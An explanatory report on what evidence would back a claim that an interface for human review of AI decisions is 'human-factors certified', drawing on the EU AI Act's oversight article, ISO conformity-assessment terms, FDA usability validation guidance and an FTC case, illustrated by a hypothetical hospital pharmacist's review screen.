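# Human-factors certification claims for interfaces used to review AI decisions: what evidence would support them

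## What is a review interface, and what does human-factors engineering ask of it?

A review interface is the screens and controls a person uses to inspect an AI system's decision and accept, change or reject it. A radiologist uses one to check a suspected bleed that software has marked on a head scan, and a lecturer uses one to check the grades a language model gave to exams. The person who reviews decisions in real work is called the operator, or the "user" in medical rules. Some software projects describe their review interface as certified, validated or compliant in human factors, the field concerned with fitting equipment to the people who use it.

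*Article 14* of the EU AI Act, as the European Commission publishes it, requires a high-risk AI system to come with suitable interface tools so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking for oneself. The duties apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the class of system, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* page.

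### Approving, monitoring and auditing

An operator's task at the screen depends on when the review happens. In approval, the AI system proposes an action and takes it only after the operator accepts. Repeated requests can weaken this control because people tire of them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports that users sometimes stop paying attention to permission prompts when a task takes dozens of actions. Its coding tool therefore has a mode in which the user reviews and edits a whole plan once, and can still step in while the plan runs.

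In monitoring, decisions take effect automatically. The operator watches them and can stop or reverse one, usually within a limited time.

In auditing, the operator reads records afterwards, too late to change the case on the screen, so any benefit goes to later cases. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors on a university statistics course who spent three months reading anonymized logs of an AI learning assistant that served 159 students. Each week the tutors commented on at least five conversations. They found the work repetitive and remained unsure whether their comments mattered, even after the researchers had modified the interface. Eight tutors on one course are too few to show how common this is, but the cause is clear. Their comments went into the model only once, and the researchers conclude that no interface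 can make up for a missing link between an intervention and its effect.

Researchers disagree about whether approval counts as oversight. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a person whose contribution the process needs to produce any output from a person who stands outside the process and can correct it. As Faas and colleagues present the argument, someone who must approve every output acts as a gate, and provides no oversight if they approve outputs routinely. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) seems to define oversight more broadly. It includes deliberate monitoring and intervention that make harm less likely or less severe, and one of its examples is a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on a single patient. For anyone judging a review interface, the label matters less than the concern that an operator can press "accept"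 several hundred times a day without exercising any judgment, and leave a log that may look just like a careful colleague's.

A single AI system may need all three kinds of review. Gaube and colleagues describe frontline staff who correct individual outputs, developers who watch for a gradual decline in accuracy across many cases, and compliance officers who enforce legal and contractual duties. Evidence from one kind of review applies poorly to the others, since an auditor typically works without time pressure and can no longer stop the decision under review.

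### A hypothetical case: the pharmacist's screen

A hypothetical hospital serves as a recurring example in this report. Doctors enter medication orders, and an AI system checks each order against the patient's record and either approves it or sends it back. Approved orders go straight to the dispensing cabinet on the ward. A pharmacist sees the approvals arrive on a screen and can hold any of them before a nurse gives the dose. The team that built the screen calls it "human-factors certified" in its documentation.

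This is monitoring. If the software kept the cabinet locked until the pharmacist clicked, it would be approval. A pharmacist who reviewed last week's orders would be auditing.

One order makes the stakes concrete. The AI approves a full dose of a blood thinner for a patient whose kidneys began to fail overnight. Her body can no longer clear the drug at the usual rate, so it will build up and she may bleed. To protect her, the pharmacist has to do four things:

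1. Notice the unsafe approval. It is one row among many, and the AI has marked it as fine.
2. Find the information that shows it is unsafe, here a kidney test that came back at six in the morning.
3. Hold the order, meaning this order and not the one above it, before the nurse gives the dose.
4. Confirm that the hold took effect. If the cabinet has already released the drug, the pharmacist must telephone the ward.

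Errors are harder to notice when there are many decisions to review. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists twenty minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 exam answers, or about fifteen seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found that approach ineffective and frustrating. This was a design workshop, and the researchers did not set out to measure how many wrong marks people caught, but a pharmacist with a full queue also has little time to check each item.

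Baum and Laux's taxonomy highlights another reason why finding the information matters. An operator can only assess a system with judgment that is at least partly independent of it. If the screen shows the pharmacist only the AI's summary of the patient, and the summary omits the morning's kidney test, the pharmacist will make the same mistake as the AI.

Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) give a more general account of what an overseer needs in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They hold that a person oversees effectively if and only if they have causal power (the means to intervene), epistemic access (enough knowledge to recognize the risk), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Of the four tasks, noticing and finding fall under epistemic access, while holding and confirming fall under causal power. Self-control and intentions depend largely on fatigue, staffing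 and motivation. A screen can help or hurt both, but a pharmacist at the end of a double shift may lack self-control even with an excellent screen.

### The vocabulary of human-factors engineering

Human-factors engineering means designing and testing equipment around what people can perceive, understand and do. Medical standards use the term "usability engineering", and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, treats the two terms as synonyms in *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016). The definitions in that guidance are a convenient starting point whether or not the pharmacist's screen would legally count as a device. FDA updated them in its August 2026 edition, but two consultancies, Research Collective and Emergo by UL, agree in *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) that the core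 expectations have not changed.

FDA describes device use as a loop. The user perceives information, interprets it, decides, and acts on the controls; the device responds with feedback, and the cycle may repeat. Errors can occur at each step. The pharmacist may never open the tab that shows the kidney result (perception), mistake the result for yesterday's (interpretation), click the wrong row (action), or read a gray icon as "held" when it means "sending" (feedback). FDA's concern is safe and effective use. Speed, ease and satisfaction are welcome but secondary, so a survey in which pharmacists say they like the screen would be weak evidence.

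A use error is an action or omission by the operator that leads to a result other than the one intended or expected. FDA's 2016 definition is narrower: the user did something, or failed to do something, contrary to what the manufacturer expected; the result surprised the user; device failure was not the sole cause; and harm followed or could have followed. The third condition matters for AI review. When the pharmacist lets the blood thinner through, the AI has failed, but the hospital put the pharmacist there to catch such faults, and the harm required both failures. FDA has a category for hazards that arise from use and device failure together, and a missed AI error seems to belong in it.

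The term does not imply that the user is to blame. Among the sources of use-related hazards, FDA lists tasks that exceed the user's abilities, controls that work against the user's expectations, and surroundings that impair attention. It also lists bad habits that the manufacturer foresaw and could have designed against. FDA excludes abnormal use, such as sabotage or recklessness that no reasonable design could prevent. Designers could have expected pharmacists to slip into skimming the queue, so it is hard to dismiss a pharmacist who does so as reckless.

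A critical task is one that could cause serious harm if the operator does it wrongly or not at all. All four of the pharmacist's tasks qualify. FDA selects critical tasks by the severity of the possible harm, not the probability of a use error, because that probability is very difficult to determine and many use errors are discovered only by watching people use the device. A project therefore cannot drop "notice an unsafe approval" from its list just because the AI seldom approves anything unsafe.

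Once a team has identified its critical tasks, FDA wants it to remove the hazard by design where it can. Protective measures such as alerts or interlocks are the second choice, and warnings and training are the last because they depend on people remembering them. For the blood thinner, the best remedy might be to show the latest kidney result in the row. A slide in the induction course telling pharmacists to look for the result would be the weakest.

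### Testing with operators

During design, a team runs formative evaluations, which are tests meant to find problems while there is still time to fix them. These can be informal. The team may use paper mock-ups, ask participants to think aloud, or recruit the company's own employees, although FDA warns that employees may be too familiar with the product or too polite about it. The results do not apply directly to the finished screen, because the screen will have changed since the tests.

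The human-factors validation test comes at the end. FDA sets four conditions for it:

- The participants represent the people who will really use the device.
- They perform all the critical tasks.
- The interface is the final design.
- The conditions are realistic enough to stand for actual use.

Thinking aloud is no longer acceptable in validation testing, because pharmacists do not narrate their work. If a team skips formative evaluation and then finds design flaws in its validation test, FDA treats that test as a formative evaluation.

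Validation is easily confused with verification, which means checking that a design meets its specification. Validating a design means checking that operators can do their job with it. The specification for the pharmacist's screen might require a new laboratory result to appear within sixty seconds, a hold button on every row, and a signal to the cabinet within two seconds of a click. An engineer could verify all of that without a pharmacist present. The screen could pass and still fail validation if pharmacists never open the panel where the result appears.

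The terms used in the standards have changed. In ISO's *Medical devices* (2007), the first edition of the international usability standard, manufacturers "verify and validate" usability. In its successor, IEC's *Medical devices* (2020), usually cited as IEC 62366-1, they "develop and evaluate" it, and the final check is a "summative evaluation". FDA cautions that some definitions of summative usability testing omit essential parts of a human-factors validation test. A project that reports a summative test therefore hasn't yet shown that it met the four conditions above.

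### Five claims in one phrase

"Human-factors certified" could mean any of these things about the pharmacist's screen:

1. The project followed a human-factors process when it designed the screen.
2. The design meets published guidelines.
3. Operators can use the screen.
4. Operators catch the AI's errors with it.
5. An independent body has confirmed one of the above.

The claim about process matters because the scope clause of IEC 62366-1 treats safety-related usability as acceptable when a manufacturer has complied with the standard's process, unless there is objective evidence to the contrary. How much that presumption is worth here depends on which hazardous scenarios the team chose to evaluate. If it considered only slips, such as holding the wrong order, and left out "pharmacist accepts an unsafe approval," it could produce extensive documentation and learn nothing about missed errors.

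A specialist can review a design against guidelines, checking the screen for legible text, consistent controls and clear alarms. The FDA recommends such reviews early in development but does not let analysis replace testing, because analysis involves no actual users and analysts often fail to anticipate use errors.

The difference between using the screen and catching errors with it is the easiest to miss, because tests of the two can look so similar. If a pharmacist is asked to hold the order for bed 12, and she finds the row, clicks and reads the confirmation correctly, she has shown that she can hold an order and confirm the hold. She hasn't shown that she can notice an unsafe approval or find it in the queue, because she was told which order to hold. To test whether she catches errors, someone has to give her a realistic queue with unsafe approvals in it and not tell her where they are.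 Gaube and colleagues treat error detection as a distinct way for oversight to be effective. They say it depends on how detectable the errors are, on the overseer's ability to identify them, and on whether the available interventions work.

A certification claim needs to report both the catch rate, which is the share of wrong AI decisions that the operator rejects or corrects, and the false override rate, which is the share of correct AI decisions that the operator rejects or changes. A pharmacist who held every order would have a perfect catch rate, but patients across the hospital would go without their medicine.

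A claim of independent confirmation is informative only if the project names what the outside body confirmed. An auditor may have reviewed the design process without ever seeing a pharmacist use the interface. "Certified" ordinarily implies that a third party was involved, whereas a developer who vouches for its own product is making a self-declaration. Citing IEC 62366-1 doesn't show that a third party was involved, because the IEC states in the standard's foreword that it does not attest conformity itself and that independent certification bodies do.

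## Who could certify a review interface, and what would the certificate cover?

The word "certified" has a settled meaning in conformity assessment, the work of demonstrating that something meets stated requirements. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define the vocabulary in ISO/IEC 17000. The standard lists products, processes, designs, persons, organizations and claims among the things an assessor may examine (ISO, 2020). To judge a certificate, a buyer needs to know who issued it, what it covers and which requirements the assessor applied.

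### Who makes the statement

ISO classifies an assessment by the assessor's relationship to the thing under assessment:

- A first party provides the thing, or is the thing. The team that built the pharmacist's screen is a first party.
- A second party has a user's interest in it, as the hospital does when it buys the screen.
- A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest.

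Certification is a third party's statement that the requirements are fulfilled. When a first party makes the same statement, ISO calls it a declaration. ISO has no special word for a second party's statement. A hospital that tests the screen thoroughly and approves it is a second party, so it has not certified the screen.

Some assessments that look independent don't meet the definition. If the developer hires a consultancy to test the screen and controls the consultancy's work, the test is still a first-party activity. ISO also counts regulators as second parties, because they represent the interests of the people who use a product. These classifications don't measure the quality of an assessment. A consultancy under contract may run a more thorough test than an independent body would, but the buyer should know that the developer had some control over it.

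Some companies describe themselves as "self-certified". The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) holds that there is no such thing, and prefers companies to say that they self-declare their compliance. It considers such a declaration truthful but thinks it carries little weight. That view may be too harsh, and IAF spoke for the accreditation business. A self-declaration backed by a published study of forty pharmacists would help a hospital more than a certificate whose requirements are not public.

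"Validated" is ambiguous in a different way, because its ISO meaning differs from its human-factors meaning. ISO defines validation as confirming that a claim is plausible for an intended future use, and verification as confirming that a claim is true of past events or results. Suppose the developer claims that pharmacists will catch most unsafe approvals on a busy ward. An assessor might validate that claim in ISO's sense by reading documents, without watching any pharmacists work.

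Accreditation is an independent body's formal recognition that a certification body works to international standards. It is optional, and ISO cautions that a certification body without it is not necessarily disreputable. It mainly gives buyers some reason to trust a certifier they have never heard of.

ISO does not issue certificates or let anyone use its logo in connection with certification. It also does not accredit the bodies that certify, according to ISO's *How to verify an accredited certification*; national accreditation bodies do that. A developer who calls a screen "ISO certified" can at best mean that another organization certified something against an ISO standard, so the buyer should ask which organization certified what, and against which standard.

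### What the certificate covers

| Object of the certificate | Example | What the assessor examines |
|---|---|---|
| Product | A named version of the pharmacist's screen | The screen, against the requirements chosen for it |
| Process | Design work under IEC 62366-1 or ISO 9241-210 | Plans, records and reports of the design work |
| Management system | An organization's handling of AI under ISO/IEC 42001 | Policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits |
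| Person | A Certified Human Factors Professional | Education, work experience and examination results |

Only a product certificate is about the screen itself. A developer can honestly earn any of the others while the screen fails.

A process certificate confirms that the team worked in the prescribed way. Under ISO 9241-210, the general standard on human-centred design, the team studies the context of use, specifies what users need, produces designs and evaluates them, repeating steps where necessary. A certificate against this standard or IEC 62366-1 is therefore some evidence that the team ran tests with users. But neither standard sets a minimum catch rate. If five of fifteen pharmacists missed the unsafe blood-thinner order, the team could in principle judge the remaining risk acceptable, document its reasons and still conform.

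ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for the organization. An auditor checks whether the developer has assigned responsibility for its AI systems, assessed their risks and followed its own procedures. One certificate may cover a department with thirty products, and the auditor may never open the pharmacist's screen. An auditor who does will probably be checking that the team completed the required steps. A team can complete them all and still produce a screen on which pharmacists miss half the unsafe orders.

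Personal certificates are even further removed from the interface. In the United States, the Board of Certification in Professional Ergonomics awards the title Certified Human Factors Professional to people who meet its education, experience and examination requirements. The holder may have led the project or only advised on it briefly, and the developer may have ignored the advice. A developer could truthfully describe the pharmacist's screen as "designed with a certified human-factors professional", but shortening this to "human-factors certified" would wrongly imply that the screen itself had been certified.

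### What a certification scheme would need

Even a product certificate is only as informative as its requirements. An assessor works under a scheme, which ISO defines as a set of rules that describes what is assessed, identifies the requirements and provides the method. ISO allows the requirements to be detailed or general. A scheme that required only legible text, consistent buttons and a visible confirmation after each hold could produce a genuine third-party certificate for the pharmacist's screen, but the certificate would not show how many unsafe approvals pharmacists catch.

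A scheme that did cover error-catching could hardly certify the screen alone, because the same screen would perform differently with another AI system or a less experienced pharmacist. ISO permits the object of certification to be a combination of things, so the certificate could name a version of the screen, a version of the AI system and a type of operator. The requirements would include a minimum catch rate and a maximum false override rate, measured in a test with operators.

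The thresholds would probably be the hardest part to agree on. A missed overdose can kill a patient within hours, whereas a student can appeal a wrong exam grade, so one catch rate would not suit every review interface. ISO (2013) publishes guidelines for developing and running product certification schemes, but they are too general to specify how many unsafe orders a pharmacist may miss.

Governments, trade associations and certification bodies can own certification schemes. A certification body can therefore write undemanding requirements, assess products against them, and truthfully call the result certification. Accreditation offers some protection against incompetent or biased assessment, but a competent and impartial assessor can still apply requirements that don't address whether reviewers miss AI errors.

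It is unclear whether any accredited scheme covers the human factors of AI review software. A developer who claims such a certificate is responsible for showing that the scheme exists. This should be easy, because the developer can name the scheme, the certification body, any accreditation body, and the certificate's exact scope. A buyer can then look for the certificate in CertSearch, a public database of accredited certificates, or ask the certification body.

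A developer cannot use a guidance document in place of a certifiable standard. *ISO 20400 certification* (2023), a note for buyers, explains that under ISO policy a certificate needs a standard with specific, auditable requirements. ISO 20400, on sustainable procurement, contains only recommendations, so the note tells buyers that offers of certification against it have no value. The same reasoning would apply to a certificate against FDA's human-factors guidance or IEC TR 62366-2, the advisory companion to IEC 62366-1.

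A genuine certificate also limits what its holder may say. IECEx runs a certification system for equipment used in explosive atmospheres. Its published product-certification terms require clients to keep their claims within the certificate's scope and to avoid statements that the certification body may consider misleading. Under terms like these, a developer with a certificate for the screen's legibility could not advertise that pharmacists catch errors when using the screen.

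### The EU AI Act's oversight rule

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight that aims to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider, which develops the system or has it developed and puts it on the market, may build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer (the organization that uses the system), or do both. The article requires these measures to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

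Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias, which is a weaker condition than resisting it. A pharmacist could read a banner about AI mistakes every morning, agree with it, and still approve the blood thinner. The broader duty of effective oversight requires more than a banner, but Article 14 sets no catch rate and no test by which a provider could show that oversight is effective.

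*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 legal analysis, argues that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce and that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. The developer decides whether the kidney result appears in the row, but the hospital decides how many orders one pharmacist must watch. A provider could therefore do everything in its power and still see its screen fail on a ward with too few staff.

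Article 14 is more concrete about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law deems it disproportionate. Even for biometric identification, the Act sets the number of reviewers and requires them to be competent, but does not specify how many false matches they must catch.

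### Who checks compliance with the Act

Many providers will check their own systems. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses of AI in eight points. For points 2 to 8, which include education, employment and access to essential services, Article 43 (as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya) prescribes a procedure called internal control. This procedure does not involve a notified body, an outside assessment organization designated under EU law.

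Internal control has three parts, which Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* (2024) sets out:

1. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act.
2. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the essential requirements, Article 14 among them.
3. It verifies that the design process and the plan for monitoring the system after release are consistent with that documentation.

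In the second step, the provider must judge whether people can oversee the system effectively. The procedure itself does not require a study of operators, so a provider could base that judgment on a description of the screen. The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. In ISO's terms this is a first-party declaration, but buyers may mistake the mark for approval by an outside body.

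Biometric systems, listed in point 1 of the annex, face stricter rules. Under Article 43, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a provider that has applied the relevant European standards may choose between internal control and assessment with a notified body. If no such standards exist, or the provider has not applied them in full, it generally needs the notified body. That body assesses the quality management system and the technical documentation, so its involvement does not guarantee that anyone has measured a catch rate either.

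AI systems that are part of regulated products follow the procedures in the law for those products. This may apply to the pharmacist's screen if its software counts as a medical device that needs outside assessment. A university's exam-grading system would more likely fall under education in Annex III, and its provider would assess it without an outside body. Two similar review interfaces could reach the market with quite different amounts of outside scrutiny.

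European standards could define "effectively overseen" more precisely. The Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, for standards that cover human oversight. A provider that follows such a standard gains a legal presumption of conformity only after the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to the standard. Following a draft may still be useful preparation. A developer who cites a draft should give its number and date.

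None of these duties applies yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force in July 2026 and postponed them. They will apply to Annex III systems from December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). They will apply to AI embedded in products under EU safety law from August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A developer who advertises compliance with Article 14 in October 2026 is therefore describing preparation for a future duty, and no authority can yet have enforced the article against the product.

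### What the law does about false claims

A US case about web accessibility shows how a regulator may treat a claim that software meets a standard for human use. The company accessiBe claimed that the AI in its plug-in, accessWidget, would make any website comply with the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) within 48 hours, and that daily rescanning would keep the site compliant as its content changed. WCAG is the prevailing international standard for making websites accessible to people with disabilities.

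The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, alleged that many sites with the plug-in failed basic criteria. The FTC's *Complaint* describes photographs of filet mignon and bison labelled "gluten-free item" for blind visitors, and a five-star rating that screen-reading software read out as a "previous" button. It cites accessibility experts who say that no automated tool can establish compliance alone and that people must test a site by hand. According to the complaint, AccessiBe's own testers found errors on nearly every site they tested by hand.

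The complaint also concerned paid reviews presented as independent. AccessiBe paid $1,900 for an article on the site Webdesigner Depot that looked like an impartial review, and approved the text before publication. It hired a marketing company to produce many more such reviews. A developer that awards its own review interface a "certified" badge may exploit the same trust, because readers give more weight to a judgment they believe came from outside.

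The FTC announced a settlement in January 2025, and the order became final on 21 April. AccessiBe had to pay $1 million. It neither admitted nor denied the allegations, so the case did not produce a court ruling on them. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, accessiBe may claim WCAG compliance only if it has "competent and reliable evidence" at the time. The order defines this as tests, studies or other evidence that:

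- rest on the expertise of professionals in the relevant area;
- come from qualified people who worked objectively;
- use methods the profession generally accepts as accurate and reliable.

For five years after it last makes a claim, the company must keep any test it has that contradicts or qualifies that claim. The order runs for at least 20 years. When the FTC announced the settlement, each violation of a final order could bring a civil penalty of up to $51,744.

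The order binds only accessiBe, but its reasoning applies fairly well to review interfaces. The FTC alleged that the claims were false, misleading or unsubstantiated when the company made them. On that approach, a developer could get into trouble for publishing the phrase "human-factors certified" without adequate evidence at the time, even if the interface later proved good. For a claim about catching errors, the professionally accepted evidence would presumably include tests with operators.

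WCAG, however, consists of success criteria that a tester can check one by one, so the FTC could identify the ones a website failed. "Human-factors certified" refers to no criteria, which might make it harder to prove false but would also leave the developer with little to cite in its defence. The case also concerned a product advertised and sold to customers, and a volunteer project that gives its software away may be in a different legal position.

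US medical-device law has a narrower rule against implying that registration means official approval. Firms that make or distribute devices generally have to register their facilities with the FDA every year, and some then display a "registration certificate" beside the product, although the FDA issues no such certificates. Under the federal regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Misbranding by reference to establishment registration or to registration number*, any representation that creates an impression of official approval because of registration is misleading and counts as misbranding, a violation of the law on device labelling and promotion. The FDA has asked 25 firms to stop producing the certificates, which went to makers of masks, respirators and other devices, according to the American Hospital Association's *FDA*.

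The FDA also says in *Important Reminders about Registration and Listing* that it does not certify devices. A developer would therefore be wrong to call the pharmacist's screen "FDA certified", even if the agency had reviewed the human-factors test and allowed the device onto the market.

In the EU, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans traders from displaying a trust mark, quality mark or equivalent without the necessary authorization. It also bans them from falsely claiming that a public or private body has approved a product. Both bans protect consumers, so a hospital buying software would have to rely on other rules, such as those on misleading advertising between businesses. The second ban could still apply to a badge that the developer designed itself, even if it copies no existing mark, if it leads a consumer to believe that an outside body approved the interface.

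## What evidence do medical device rules ask for?

FDA guidance describes how a manufacturer should test a review interface with the people who will use it, though FDA does not certify these interfaces. The guidance is far more detailed than Article 14 is on oversight. It is not binding, and a manufacturer may choose another approach that satisfies the law. Developers outside medicine have no duty to follow it, but they can borrow its methods.

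### Which rules apply to the pharmacist's screen

Whether the screen is a medical device depends on what the software does. FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) applies to software functions that meet the legal definition of a device. A function is a distinct purpose of the product, so one product may have several, and only some may qualify. Software that checks each order against the patient's record and releases the drug is much more likely to qualify than a page that lists the day's orders for stock-keeping, which probably would not.

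US law excludes from its definition of a medical device some software that gives recommendations to clinicians. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation. The hospital's AI does more than recommend, because its approval sends the order to the cabinet. Its developer might therefore find the exclusion hard to claim. A university's exam-grading screen is not a medical device.

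The August 2026 revision of FDA's main human-factors guidance was modest. According to the consultancy Research Collective, it updated definitions, shortened the section on documentation, and removed an appendix that outlined the report to FDA. The consultancy expects programs built on the 2016 edition to need few changes, so that edition's test instructions remain a good guide.

### From users to critical tasks

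IEC 62366-1 and FDA's guidance describe much the same process. Under the IEC standard, the manufacturer first writes a use specification, which describes who will use the device, where and for what. It then identifies the use errors people could make and the hazards that could follow, and describes the scenarios in which this could happen. It selects scenarios for the final test, called the summative evaluation, then specifies the interface, and designs and evaluates it in rounds before running that test. One difference is that the IEC standard allows a manufacturer to test a subset of the hazard-related scenarios, chosen by the severity of the possible harm, whereas FDA wants every critical task in the test.

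The pharmacist is only one of the screen's users, because FDA counts everyone who operates or handles a device, including the people who install and maintain it. FDA treats two groups of users as separate when they perform different tasks, or when they differ in ways likely to affect how they use the device. A specialist who sets the AI's alert thresholds is in a separate group from the pharmacists because the tasks are different. A night pharmacist who covers six wards probably belongs in the same group as her daytime colleagues.

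The manufacturer also describes the surroundings where the device will be used. FDA's examples include poor light, noise that masks an alarm, clutter, and several similar devices in one room. In a hospital pharmacy, the more likely problems are a ringing telephone and a second monitor showing another queue.

The use-related risk analysis is a systematic search for what users could do wrong and how much harm could follow. Two members of FDA's human-factors team, Fiala and Maiorana (2026), in *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance*, present the table that FDA recommends for it, in which each user task has a row. For the pharmacist's first task, the entries might be:

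| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| User task | Notice an unsafe approval |
| Possible use error | Pharmacist leaves the order approved |
| Hazardous situation | Full dose of blood thinner goes to a patient with failing kidneys |
| Potential harm | Bleeding |
| Severity | Life-threatening |
| Critical task | Yes |
| Risk control | Latest kidney result appears in the order's row |
| Validation method | Simulated shift with an unmarked unsafe approval in the queue |

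A team can do this analysis with failure mode and effects analysis, which starts with the pharmacist's actions and examines how each could go wrong. It can also use fault tree analysis, which starts with the hazard, here an unsafe dose that reaches a patient, and works back to its possible causes. Fault tree analysis may suit a review interface better, because a pharmacist who misses an AI error does nothing visible. A team that studies her clicks one by one could overlook her mistake.

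FDA also wants the team to look for problems people have had with similar devices. Sources include complaint files, FDA's database of device problem reports, and the newsletters of the Institute for Safe Medication Practices. Another method is contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch people use an existing device at their normal workplace. For example, researchers might spend an afternoon with a working pharmacist and find that nobody opens the laboratory panel when the queue is long.

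The team revises the list of critical tasks as it learns more, partly through formative evaluation. One round might compare a design that shows every patient's kidney result with one that shows only abnormal results. Another might establish how much training pharmacists need. FDA suggests automated data capture when interactions are subtle or fast. A log of which orders a pharmacist opened, and for how long, would suit a review interface. FDA also warns that participants may be unrealistically careful during a test, which can lead the team to underestimate problems. For example, pharmacists who know that a developer is counting missed errors will probably check orders more carefully than they do at the end of a night shift.

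### Running the validation test

The final test needs representative users, all the critical tasks, the final interface and realistic conditions. FDA draws several practical consequences from this.

The manufacturer's employees should not take part, except in rare cases where all users necessarily work for the manufacturer. A hospital that builds a screen for its own pharmacists might fit the exception, although pharmacists who helped design it would still be poor test subjects. Participants should generally live in the United States if the results are to support use there, because clinical practice, units of measurement and language can differ elsewhere. FDA's general minimum is 15 people from each distinct population.

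Participants should receive roughly the same training as real users, and some time should pass before the test, because people forget. An hour is enough in some cases, but others require a day or more. If a developer tells pharmacists that the AI often misses kidney problems and tests them five minutes later, the results would be weak evidence of how colleagues who took an online course months earlier would perform.

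Before the test, the manufacturer defines what counts as success on each task. It groups tasks into scenarios that follow a natural workflow, and participants repeat critical tasks that they would repeat in normal use. The test should include rare situations if an error could cause serious harm.

This last point creates a difficulty for AI review, where unsafe approvals should be rare. If the AI wrongly approves one order in 500, a pharmacist who reviews 60 orders in a realistic session will probably see no unsafe approvals. If the team plants ten among those 60 orders, she will soon realize that the session is not like an ordinary shift. FDA asks for careful thought about infrequent tasks but does not prescribe a ratio of unsafe approvals to orders, so the team has to choose one and justify it.

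During the session, participants work as independently and naturally as possible. They may consult the manual if they would have it at work, but nobody should tell them to. FDA's rule against thinking aloud matters especially in AI review, because a pharmacist who has to explain why she is leaving an order alone may check it more carefully than usual.

Observers record whether each participant succeeds and any close calls, in which a participant makes a potentially harmful error but recovers in time. For example, a pharmacist might hold the wrong order, then notice and correct the mistake. Observers should time a task only if speed matters clinically and the manufacturer has defined the task as time-critical in advance. Holding a dose before the nurse gives it would qualify, but getting through the queue quickly would not.

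Some essential knowledge cannot be tested by watching users work. For instance, a pharmacist may need to know that the AI has no access to results from outside laboratories. FDA recommends testing such knowledge with open-ended, neutrally worded questions.

Interviews follow the tasks and cannot replace observation. FDA points out that a participant may make several errors, notice none of them and have no complaints. This is likely to be common in AI review, since a pharmacist who misses the blood-thinner order has no reason to think anything went wrong and may even praise the screen. The interviewer therefore has to raise each error the observers saw and ask how it happened.

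If a simulation cannot reproduce the conditions that matter, FDA recommends testing in actual use after appropriate simulated testing. On a working ward, the pharmacist would face real interruptions and fatigue. But the team could not ethically plant an unsafe order for a real patient, and it might wait a long time for the AI to make a suitable mistake. Another weakness of a clinical study is that participants generally receive different training and closer supervision than ordinary users.

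### Explaining the errors that remain

FDA sets no pass mark for the validation test. The manufacturer analyzes the results qualitatively, looking for the root cause of every use error, close call and difficulty, and considering what harm each could have caused. For the design to pass, the test should reveal no problem that could cause serious harm and that changing the interface could eliminate or reduce.

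Suppose three of fifteen pharmacists miss the unsafe order. One never opens the panel with the kidney result. Another reads yesterday's value. The third sees the correct value but assumes the AI has already taken it into account. Showing the latest result in the row, with its date, might prevent the first two errors. The third error looks like automation bias, and its cause is harder to establish. The AI's green tick may resemble a completed safety check, or the pharmacist may trust the AI because it has been right for months. FDA expects the analysis to identify the specific aspect of the interface that caused the problem, so recording "user inattention" as the cause would not be enough.

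If participants made errors on critical tasks and the manufacturer proposes more training or better instructions, it has to give FDA new data showing that these reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The manufacturer also cannot leave a fixable, potentially harmful flaw for the next version. After a redesign, it tests the modified elements again but can limit the new test to the aspects of use they affect. A reminder to stay alert would therefore count as a solution for the pharmacist who trusted the AI only if the developer could show that it works.

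FDA will consider an interface even if serious errors persist, but the manufacturer has to show that it cannot practically reduce them further and that the device's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. For the pharmacist's screen, the manufacturer would need to estimate how many unsafe orders the AI and the pharmacists stop together.

A validation test of this kind is good at finding design flaws but poor at estimating how often people will make errors. FDA notes that clinical trials generally have much larger samples so that their results can be statistically significant. If all fifteen pharmacists catch the planted order, the developer has evidence that the screen has no glaring defect, but not evidence for a claim such as "pharmacists catch 95% of unsafe approvals."

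### What the manufacturer sends to FDA

A manufacturer does not always have to submit the results of a validation test. FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2026) covers how much human-factors information should accompany an application to market a device. FDA announced this final guidance on 29 May 2026 and began to apply it on 1 August. It uses four questions, called Decision Points, to place each submission in one of three categories:

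- **A.** Is this a modification of a device that FDA has already authorized? If so, go to B; if not, go to C. A new device can also go to B if the manufacturer relies on human-factors evidence from one of its own marketed devices with a similar interface.
- **B.** Does anything change in the interface, users, uses, environments, training or labelling? If not, the submission is in Category 1. If so, go to C.
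- **C.** Does a new device have critical tasks, or does a modification add or affect any? If not, the submission is in Category 2. If so, go to D.
- **D.** Considering the interface's history of use, its complexity and the adequacy of existing risk controls, should FDA receive new validation data? If not, the submission is in Category 2. If so, it is in Category 3.

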